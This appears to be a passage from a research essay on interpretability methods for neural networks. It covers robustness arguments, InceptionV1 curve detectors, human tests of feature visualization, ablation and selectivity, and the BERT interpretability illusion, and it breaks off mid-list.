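Wimsatt, one of the main defenders of robustness, pointed out in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) that if several methods make errors independently, the chance that all of them are wrong shrinks quickly as methods are added. With three methods that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But he also warned of illusions of robustness, in which the methods only seem independent. The methods may share an assumption that scientists don't notice for years.

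Wimsatt's main example comes from biology. By the late 1970s, many mathematical models implied that group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others, should rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then found strong group selection in laboratory populations of flour beetles and re-examined the models. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, but five were common. Each of the twelve models made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made them all. Wimsatt describes all five assumptions as unrealistic and says that each alone made group selection look much weaker. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a wish to dismiss it can't fully explain why they made these assumptions. Wimsatt blamed a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

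One laboratory example is the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane that electron microscopists first saw in certain bacteria in the 1950s. According to *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994), for about 15 years they interpreted images of specimens prepared by a variety of techniques as evidence that mesosomes existed. Biologists thought the structure might help cells replicate. *Two artists combine art science and skepticism* reports that in the late 1970s, researchers realised that mesosomes appeared only in cells treated with chemical fixatives, which meant that the preparation had been creating them.

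Philosophers disagree about what this episode shows. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that it counts against robustness as a test of what is real. He held that the microscopists had not used robustness to decide whether mesosomes existed, and would not have been justified in doing so. Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research supports robustness as a test, because the more robust body of data ultimately went against the mesosome and the microscopists were right to reject it for that reason. Hudson took a third position in *Mesosomes* (1999), that the microbiologists had reasoned from the reliability of their experimental procedures.

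Culp's reply is a good account of how robustness could expose the mistake, but it would have been less help to someone working ten years earlier. The early preparations varied too, though apparently not enough in the fixation step. A microscopist who did not yet suspect the fixatives could easily have thought the evidence was already diverse.

### Reliability and rival explanations

In his 2026 paper, Hudson extends his criticism to arguments from agreement in general. He argues that if any slightly different repetition counted as new evidence, scientists could make a claim almost as certain as they liked by repeating one mediocre experiment. This objection works against a careless version of the argument but not against the calculation above, because two runs of a biased experiment are not independent. If a faulty instrument caused a false positive in the first run, it will probably cause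 one in the second.

Two of Hudson's other examples are harder to answer. In one, the ten witnesses agree on the number plate, but the driver has fitted a false one. Their agreement is excellent evidence of what the plate displayed, but not of the car's real number. In the other, researchers invent a category of animal made up of all horses and all dogs. Tests based on genes, appearance and expert opinion would agree about which animals belong to it, but this would not make it a natural category. A label for a neuron could have the same defect if it combined two unrelated things that the neuron responds to.

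Hudson concludes that confidence should come from the quality of each procedure, not from agreement between procedures. This advice is sensible but hard to apply in interpretability. Researchers have few known correct interpretations to check a method against, so they often rely on agreement to judge its quality.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* offers a more practical way to judge whether a new result adds anything. In his account, a new test is usefully different if the favoured explanation leads us to expect the same result again and a remaining rival leads us to expect its absence. He points out that some of the best evidence in science comes from nearly identical experiments. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. The unusual shape of that pollen might have caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants. Some force in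 living things might have caused it, so he tried powdered minerals. These experiments shared most of their equipment and many possible errors, but each could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

By this standard, photographs of pugs, which have hardly any snout, are a better second test of the dog neuron than a probe trained on the original photographs. The probe would probably succeed even if the neuron responded to snouts. But researchers have to think of a rival explanation before they can test it, and the makers of the twelve group selection models could not test an assumption they had not noticed.

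### What interpretability methods can share

The table lists some common pairs of methods and errors that could affect both. Whether these errors affect a given study depends on how the researchers carried it out.

| Methods | What they can share | How both could support a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar search and probing | The dataset | Nearly every dog in the photographs has a long snout, so a snout neuron does well on both |
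| Exemplar search and feature visualization | A focus on the highest activations | Both leave out weaker responses, which may be to cats |
| Exemplar search and a score for how well the label fits | The labeller | One language model writes the label and also judges which texts match it, with the same misunderstanding each time |
| Exemplar search and ablation | A pipeline | The label "dog" leads the researcher to measure accuracy on dogs and not on other animals with snouts |
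| Probing and steering | Linearity, and often a pipeline | The probe finds a direction for snouts, and steering along it also makes the answer "dog" more likely |
| Linear probes and SAE features | Linearity, and often the dataset | Both find a direction that matches the concept only on the kinds of input in the dataset |
| Ablation and activation patching | The inputs and the measure of output | The component affects the chosen measure for a reason unrelated to the concept |
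| Feature visualization and ablation | Often only the labeller | Someone sees a snout in the picture, writes "dog", and tests only dogs |

The dataset is probably the easiest of these to change. Sharkey and colleagues' example, in which the same direction seemed to mean different things in different collections of text, suggests that researchers should change the dataset routinely. They can also sample inputs from the whole range of activations instead of focusing on high ones. To avoid relying on one labeller, they can have a second person or model describe the evidence without seeing the first label. This helps less if both labellers are language models with similar training, because they may make similar mistakes.

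The assumption of linearity is hard to avoid, because linear probes, SAEs and most steering methods all treat a concept as a direction. If two of these methods calculate the direction from the same labelled activations, their results will tend to be similar whatever the labels capture. Suppose every true sentence in a dataset is also a familiar one. A probe for truth and a steering direction equal to the difference between the average activations on true and false sentences could both pick up familiarity. Their similarity would show only that both calculations had found the same difference in the data.

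In a pipeline, one method's output is the next one's input, so the later method inherits the choice of component and usually the label. The later result still has some value, because an ablation can fail to change anything even when exemplar search chose the neuron. Also, if a researcher picks the neuron with the highest dog score from 1,000 candidates, part of that score is probably luck. Testing the neuron with a probe on the same photographs may reproduce the luck, while using fresh photographs should remove it.

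Fresh photographs from the same source will not remove the confusion between dogs and snouts, because the new dogs will have snouts too. Repeating a test on such photographs is replication, which protects against chance and careless mistakes, such as an error in one team's code. Protecting against systematic error requires independent confirmation, which is a test that would probably give a different result if the suspected error were present. Using a new method does not guarantee this. If the worry is snouts, a probe trained on another thousand ordinary dog photographs is closer to a replication of the exemplar search than to an independent check on it.

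## Curve detectors in an image network: many methods agree

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, has ten neurons in one of its earlier layers, 3b, that seem to detect curves, each at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying these neurons for *Curve Detectors*. They chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images at all. Most accepted that early layers detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges.

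They divided their interpretation into four claims:

- Causality. The neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to appear with curves.
- Generality. They respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity. They have no meaningful second function.
- Family. Together, they cover all orientations.

Here the picture causes the neuron's activity. None of the four claims is that the neurons are necessary for the network to classify images correctly.

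The team argued that if every perspective on a neuron supports the same interpretation, "it's unlikely we're missing something big". The strength of this argument depends on how independent the perspectives are.

### Optimised images and photographs

Feature visualization produced a picture of a curve for each neuron. If two stimuli activated a neuron equally strongly, the optimisation might still produce the same one each time. The team therefore added a term that rewards differences between the pictures, and still got curves. This is good evidence against a second stimulus that activates the neurons as strongly as curves do, but not against one that activates them weakly.

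The pictures also contained short lines perpendicular to the curve, which the team called combing. They considered several explanations but did not favour any of them. For instance, clock faces and wheels have such lines, or combing might help the network detect fur. They might not have noticed combing if they had tested only plain drawn curves.

For photographs, they concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379. Like the others, it computes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The sum averaged about -200 and was positive in only 11 per cent of cases. Strong activations were rarer still, so the twenty photographs that activated the neuron most would have shown very little of what it does.

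The team therefore sampled photographs from the whole range, including the negative sums. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimised picture. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise imperfect. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees off. A neuron that responded to curves of every orientation would not produce this order.

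Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the team multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the neuron's weights, which gives each earlier neuron's contribution to the weighted sum. They then synthesized pictures of those contributions, and the pictures showed curves.

### What happens at weak activations

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves at about the right orientation, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so that rare strong activations were well represented. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and strong activations were highly selective for curves.

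Weak activations were less clear. Many came from images that Cammarata had not put in either of the first two groups. Once the team allowed for how rare strong activations are, the neuron also seemed to respond weakly or not at all to most of the images he had labelled as curves. They thought labelling errors were partly responsible, so they did not report how reliably the neuron responds when a curve is present.

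Instead, they calculated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images adds as much to the average as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the average. They considered this figure conservative and consistent with their interpretation, but the other 45 per cent came from images in which a careful observer had not seen a suitable curve.

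They suggested that these were labelling errors or noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves and could not always tell whether a faint curve was real. Pictures of the earlier neurons' contributions often showed a subtle curve that he had missed, and the team concluded that in these cases the neuron was a "superhuman curve detector".

This check is weaker than it looks because most of the neuron's important inputs are detectors for lines and small curves, so a picture of their contributions could look like a curve even if those inputs were responding to a random texture. Having a second person label the same photographs would have been a more independent check. The claim of purity is therefore well supported for strong activations but much less settled for weak ones.

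### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs are not labelled with the orientation and radius of every curve, so the team drew curves with varied orientation and curvature and recorded each neuron's activation for every combination. Some drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The drawings that activated the neurons most matched the optimised pictures in orientation and curvature. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii but a much narrower range of orientations, and changing the colour had little effect.

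The team also used drawings to test shapes that might be confused with curves. A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the neurons responded partially to edges in a narrow band of orientations, so they might have been responding to any shape with a suitably oriented part. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. An angle activated a neuron somewhat when one of its lines followed the tangent of the preferred curve, and most when the whole angle resembled that curve. The team then rounded the corner in steps until it became an arc, and the highest activation rose at every step. It should not have risen if the neurons were responding only to the straight parts.

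In the same drawings, barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" therefore describes a neuron's responses across many drawings better than it predicts the response to a particular one.

To compare the neurons, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose, which confirms that the neurons prefer particular orientations in natural images. But when the team plotted the whole family's responses to drawn curves, they found two large gaps and some smaller ones, which they partly explained by other neurons that respond to two very different orientations. The claim that the ten neurons span all orientations was therefore too strong.

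### The weights and a hand-written replacement

*Zoom In* also describes how the network builds the curve detectors in 3b from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each connection between two neurons is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. If the neurons prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, and if they prefer opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron thus adds up evidence for short pieces of its curve and subtracts evidence for curves facing the other way.

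This explains why curves at the wrong orientation produced the most negative sums among the photographs. Two very different methods agree on this specific prediction, although they are not fully independent, because the team needed labels for the earlier neurons to interpret the weights. *Zoom In* also reports many smaller weights whose role nobody understood, and some of these could produce the unexplained weak activations.

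Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested their understanding of curve detectors by building their own. They set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, about 50,000 parameters, from their account of the algorithm instead of by training. The neurons they built responded approximately as the originals did to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, but did not reproduce the originals' robustness to colour and texture.

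This test could easily have failed if the account had been badly wrong. It shows that the algorithm is enough to produce the main pattern of responses, but not that the original neurons do nothing else, because a comparison on drawn curves can't reveal a function that only photographs would trigger.

Evidence that the network uses the neurons also comes mainly from weights. Neurons in the next layer that take input from curve detectors respond to shapes such as circles and spirals, and the weights connect them in the expected way. Ablating the ten neurons would be a more direct test. *Curve Detectors* mentions ablation as a technique that came out of the project, but reports no such test.

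### Which rivals the evidence rules out

The table sorts the evidence by the rival explanations it could expose and the errors it might share with other evidence.

| Evidence | Rivals it can expose | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | A second stimulus that the neuron likes equally | Leaves out weak activations |
| Photographs from the whole range | Curves at other orientations, and other causes of weak activations | One person labelled the images, for one neuron |
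| Drawn curves and angles | Edges, corners, colours and other orientations | The researchers chose which shapes to draw |
| Rotated photographs | Other orientations | The photographs already activated one of the neurons |
| Weights | Inhibition or excitation by the wrong shapes | The labels of earlier neurons may be wrong |
| Hand-written neurons | An algorithm that can't produce the observed responses | The comparison uses the same kind of drawings |

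Photographs, drawings and weights come closest to independent evidence. A misleading correlation in the photographs would not affect the drawings, and neither set of images would determine the weights. Results from all three differ between curves at the preferred orientation and curves at other orientations, so this part of the case comes closest to meeting Campbell and Fiske's standard.

The evidence that the neurons distinguish curves from edges and corners is less varied. Cammarata's labels had no separate category for either, so an image of a straight edge counted as unrelated, like any other image without a curve. The sampled photographs suggest that straight lines produce sums near zero, but the systematic comparisons with edges and corners used drawings. In terms of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, the team compared several traits by one method and only some of them by the others.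 They also didn't compute correlations between methods, which would have shown how large the margins were.

### Missing detectors and a single curve

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) investigated gaps in the orientations the family covers by training an SAE on the part of layer 3b that contains most of the curve detectors. Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. The network therefore had information about these orientations in directions across several neurons. Gorton used the same kind of drawn curves as the original team, so the results are easy to compare, but any quirks of the drawings affect both sets. For photographs, Gorton sampled from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation.

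Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two features that each responded to one of the curves and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger penalty on activation, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened, as expected if the third feature was a failure of the SAE. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report built on examples, and did not test how often SAEs improve on neurons.

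The original evidence for the distinction between curves and lines depended mostly on drawings of edges and corners. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) adds a second method. It trained a relative of the SAE on layer 3b's activations for images under transformations such as rotation and reflection. Features for curves and lines had distinctly different patterns of similarity across these transformations. This makes sense, because half a turn leaves a straight line unchanged but makes a curve face the opposite way.

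In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) questioned whether separate curve detectors are the right components to interpret. Their method resembles an SAE, but each unit is a block of several directions instead of one. One block was active for drawn curves at every orientation. As the curve turned, the block's contribution to the activations traced a closed loop, so the position on the loop gave the curve's angle.

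They divided this loop into patterns that repeat a whole number of times during a full turn. The patterns that repeat once, twice and three times accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance respectively. The pattern that repeats twice has the same value for curves oriented 180 degrees apart. Fel and colleagues think that it explains why some families of curve neurons in the network respond equally to both orientations.

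Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous representation, and that its division into many features is an artefact of the SAE. The block is a more compact description, but ten neurons with overlapping preferences would also trace a loop as a curve turned, and the loop would generally contain several repeating patterns. They compared their patterns with a random baseline, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't settle whether later layers use the block as a unit. The three accounts agree that this part of the network represents the orientation of curves, but disagree about whether the component is a neuron, a direction or a block.

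### Why curves are easier to test than dogs

A few numbers, such as curvature and orientation, describe a simple curve, and many of the rival features a neuron might detect differ from it only in those numbers. Setting the curvature to zero gives a straight edge, and changing the orientation by 180 degrees gives the opposing curve. Researchers can vary one property while holding the others constant. They can also test the whole range of values instead of a few examples, which may reveal a response to a rival they hadn't thought of.

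There is no similar set of numbers that one could adjust to turn a dog into a fox while keeping its snout the same. *Zoom In* suggests using a 3D model to make pictures of a dog's head from different angles, and notes that such methods take much more effort for abstract features. Changing the angle would test whether a neuron responds to dogs from every side, but not whether it responds to the snout, because the snout turns with the head.

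Even a complete set of drawn curves tests only how a neuron responds to differences between curves. Neuron 406 in layer 4a, the layer after 3b, responded to drawings as if it detected upward-facing curves, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

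## Image classifier units: natural exemplars, optimised images and ablation

Researchers studied the curve detectors for months, but they label most units in an image classifier after looking only at the photographs that activate the unit most, or at an optimised image. From 2018 onwards, several groups tested how much these quicker methods reveal, and whether the units with the clearest labels are the ones a network relies on. Some of their results seemed to contradict one another, often because the groups used a single word, such as "importance", for two different properties.

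Most networks in these studies are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), in which a channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. Researchers usually treat a channel as one unit and average its activation over all positions.

### Predicting what activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well photographs and optimised images help people predict a unit's activation. The units came from InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible, either all photographs or all optimised images. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated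 the unit strongly. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a different task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each copy with a square patch. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other reduced it as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Chance accuracy was 50% in both tasks.

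| Task | Photographs as references | Optimised images as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the activating photograph (first experiment) | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| Pick the activating photograph (second experiment) | 91% | 72% | – |
| Pick the less damaging patch | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

In the first task, photographs were clearly more helpful than optimised images, and participants answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Choosing units with especially clear optimised images made no significant difference either.

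However, the reference photographs and the new photographs came from the same dataset and the same extremes of activation. If the top photographs for a dog unit all show grass, the new one probably does too, and a participant could match the grass without knowing whether the unit responds to it. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the score for photographs is closer to reliability than to validity, because it compares two samples obtained by one method. Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that photographs had an unfair advantage, and replied that researchers mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That is a good reason to use exemplars in practice, but the participants' accuracy still doesn't measure whether a label is correct.

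The patch task largely removes this advantage because both choices are copies of the same photograph. In this task, photographs helped no more than optimised images. We would expect this if resemblance had produced some of the earlier gap, but the task was hard enough that it could have hidden a real difference. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63 per cent accuracy without any information about the unit.

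Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimised images gave participants no advantage over natural photographs in the patch task. Supporters of optimised images had argued that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. If participants had learned the cause from these images, they should have been better at judging which part of the photograph mattered. Participants who saw five photographs and four optimised images together also did no better than those who saw either kind alone.

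The first task therefore measures whether people can recognise photographs that activate a unit, and the second measures whether they know which part of a photograph activates it. Photographs helped more than optimised images with the first task, and neither helped much with the second. Both scores measure how useful the pictures are to people, so a score can be high because participants answered correctly for the wrong reason, or low because an accurate picture was too strange to use.

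### How far the predictions extend

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks. Photographs helped more than optimised images for every network, with accuracy of about 80 per cent. Larger and newer networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

A small change in the task produced a more worrying result. For two of the networks, the team drew the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. These photographs still activated the unit more strongly than almost all others, but accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were optimised images. The activations formed one continuous distribution, so there was no obvious reason to expect the unit to behave differently in this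 range. People who had seen only the extremes had learned little about what the unit did just below them. The curve detector team avoided this problem by sampling photographs from the whole range of activations.

Zimmermann and colleagues also compared how well people did on each unit with photographs and with optimised images. The two scores were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general trend. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to a test of convergent validity, but the trait it measures is how easily people can use pictures of a unit, not the concept the unit represents. Participants never had to name a concept, so the team could not check whether the two kinds of picture suggested the same one. A unit might score 90 per cent with both methods even if people looked for dogs in the photographs and grass in the optimised images.

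Later work has made the optimised images more natural and such scores easier to obtain. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results. Because they validated it against those results, it too measures usefulness.

*VITAL* (2025) adjusts optimised images towards the statistics of natural ones, and it did better than earlier visualization methods in a study with 58 participants. In one task, participants rated how well an optimised image reflected photographs that strongly activated the same neuron, so agreement with exemplar search was a measure of success. If developers improve feature visualization by this measure, its agreement with exemplars will become less surprising and so weaker evidence. The patch task avoids this problem because the network's activations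 determine the right answer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a version of the patch task to compare a newer visualization method, MACO, with older ones.

### Networks built to mislead

An optimised image can be misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose optimised images are unrelated to how the units respond to photographs.

One of their designs starts with a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. The team added a small classifier that detects whether the network's input is a photograph or a product of optimisation. This is easy, because optimisation never produces anything that looks like a photograph. The classifier was right 99.5 per cent of the time. A new unit then combines the three signals. Let F be the activation of the feather unit, D the activation of the doughnut unit, and k a number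 larger than either. Let z be 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimised image. The new unit computes:

max(0, D − kz) + max(0, F − k(1 − z))

For a photograph, the first term is zero and the second is F, so the unit responds to feathers. During optimisation, the first term is D and the second is zero, so the process produces an image of a doughnut. When the team changed the optimised images of every unit in InceptionV1's last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

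Another design, which needs no classifier, adds a term that stays at zero for photographs and dominates at higher activations. This works because optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. When the team applied this design to a different network, all 512 units in one layer had nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

In these networks, feature visualization does not provide reliable evidence of how a unit responds to photographs. The networks were deliberately built this way, so they do not show that ordinary training produces similar units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also manipulate a unit's top photographs.

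### A check on an ordinary network

The team looked for a similar problem in an unmodified InceptionV1, using units in the last layer. The correct labels for these units are known because training assigns one unit to each class. The team made ten optimised images for each of ten classes. At every layer, they correlated the activations for an optimised image with those for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the result so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

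The optimised images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network. At these layers, photographs of a cat resembled the optimised image for "cat" about as little as they resembled photographs of aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

An anonymous reviewer asked whether optimised images scored badly only because they differ from the network's training data. The team recalculated the baselines with two other sets of photographs, including one with no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled one another more than optimised images resembled photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result. Optimised images might still be much further from the training data than either set, but the problem would remain even if that explained it.

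The measurements by Geirhos and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The correlation covers every activation in a layer, more than 800,000 in the largest, including many that respond to the background. An optimised image could activate the few units that matter most for "cat" and differ from a cat photograph in almost all the others. The rescaling also hides how similar two cat photographs are to each other, and in early layers they may not be very similar.

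The check shows that optimised images activate the final unit by an unusual route, not that they depict the wrong thing. "Reliable" could refer to either the route or the depiction, so I would not count this result as a second outright failure of the method. It is still a good reason not to use an optimised image to explain how earlier layers recognise a cat in a photograph.

Passing the check would also be weak evidence that a unit's label is correct. As the team points out, a unit might respond to grass while its optimised image shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The image would pass the check, but the label "cow" would be wrong.

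### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what we can learn about a unit from its lowest and highest activations. Suppose a unit's input is a single number from 0 to 1, and we know only that its activation has a minimum of 0 at input 0 and a maximum of 1 at input 1. One such unit might stay at 0 until the input reaches 0.5 and then climb to 1. Another might climb to 1 by input 0.5 and stay there. Their activations at input 0.5 are 0 and 1, so any prediction for that input must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, which is no better than always guessing an activation of 0.5.

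The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. For any unit and any rule for predicting activations from the extremes, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule does no better than guessing the midpoint. We can't even be sure whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, such as that the activation is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number.

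This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often training produces such units. Borowski's participants could predict activations from optimised images 82 per cent of the time on the easy task, so many real units must be more predictable than the worst case. The argument also applies to exemplar search, since two units can share their top ten photographs and differ on the rest. It therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images, though it does strengthen the case for sampling weaker activations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods.

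### Overall damage and damage to one class

Neither kind of picture shows whether the network uses a unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

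Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on test images. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity correlated only weakly (0.095) with the drop in performance. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was -0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying a unit through its preferred inputs might be misleading.

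Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how much ablating a unit lowered accuracy on each class. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, and the photographs that activate one of its units most strongly show beds. Ablating this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

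Losses like these barely change overall accuracy. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss on one class lowers it by 23/365, or about 0.06 points, and small gains on other classes can cancel that drop.

Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding in their own networks: ablating more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less. But it also tended to do more damage to whichever class suffered most. Differences between the two teams' networks therefore can't explain the disagreement, and ablation did not fail in either study. "Importance" was being used to mean both a unit's effect on overall accuracy and its effect on the worst-hit class, and greater selectivity predicts only the second kind of importance.

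### Does the damage match the label?

Any ablation will affect some class most, if only by chance, so a large drop in accuracy for that class is not enough to show that a unit is specialised. Zhou and colleagues therefore ablated random directions in the same layer for comparison. Removing a unit usually reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did.

Even then, a large loss on one class does not show that the unit's label fits that class. Removing a unit selective for beds could do the most harm to the recognition of waterfalls. In the team's examples, the worst-affected classes fitted the top photographs well. The team also tested this more systematically by training a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict, from a unit's measured responses to all the classes, which class would be worst affected. On two other copies, it was right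 for 38 per cent of units. Choosing among the 365 classes at random would be right 0.3 per cent of the time, although the fair baseline may be higher if some classes are often the worst affected.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a multitrait-multimethod comparison, because it checks whether responses and ablation identify the same class. Accuracy was well above chance, but the prediction was wrong for most units. Some mistakes may be near misses, such as a hotel room instead of a bedroom. None of the studies used exemplar search, feature visualization and ablation together to score the same units for the same concepts.

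"Selectivity" is similarly ambiguous, because a unit can be selective for a class or for a feature. Suppose a unit in the CIFAR-10 network responds only to fur, with an average activation of 9 for cats, deer, dogs and horses and 0 for the other six classes. Whichever of the four furry classes is treated as its favourite, its average over the other nine classes is 3. Its class selectivity is therefore only (9 − 3)/(9 + 3), or 0.5, even though it detects fur perfectly. Morcos and colleagues said that they had not measured selectivity for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a study by Ukita in which ablating units with strong orientation preferences did more damage than ablating units with weaker ones.

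### Using a unit and needing it

Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation can test only what a trained network relies on, not whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. To test that, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. Their review, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), reports that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them perform worse. This is compatible with the evidence about the bed unit, because a network can depend on a unit after training even if it could have learned the task another way. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters for learning in the first stages of training, so whether networks need it also depends on when researchers intervene.

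Redundancy between units is a further complication. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 per cent on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

More recent studies have used other measurements and examined other components. Accuracy changes only when an ablation changes the network's answer, so it misses smaller effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also measures the score for the correct class and its lead over the strongest alternative. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) studies individual weights instead of units, and includes a test that allows the network to be retrained after the ablation. This test comes closer than ablation alone to showing which weights are necessary.

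*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) applies the per-class approach to an audio network. In one test, the researchers ablated 26 neurons that were specific to both classical music and jazz. This had a more targeted effect on classification than ablating random neurons. It also improved the network's performance on country and pop, perhaps because those neurons had been causing mistakes. Because all 26 neurons respond to both genres, the test can't show whether any of them helps the network tell classical music from jazz.

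## Neurons explained from their top-activating text

Researchers can also use exemplar search on language models, with sentences in place of photographs. They might call a neuron a song neuron, for example, because the ten sentences that activate it most are all about songs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) repeated the search on different collections of text and showed that such labels can be badly misleading.

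### One neuron and three descriptions

BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, adds a marker to the start of each sentence. Researchers often use the marker's 768 activations in the last layer as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of these values as the activation of one neuron.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, although the network was the same and the neuron had seemed easy to interpret at first. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about what particular songs mean. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

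To find out how common this was, the team added a fourth corpus of 203,736 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences and showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, others were the top ten for a random direction, and the rest were random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set.

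| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14 per cent of the random sets, so they were not simply imagining patterns everywhere. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten is no evidence that the neuron is special. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. This average probably rests on few neurons, because the 25 sets included only five to eight per corpus.

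Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes:

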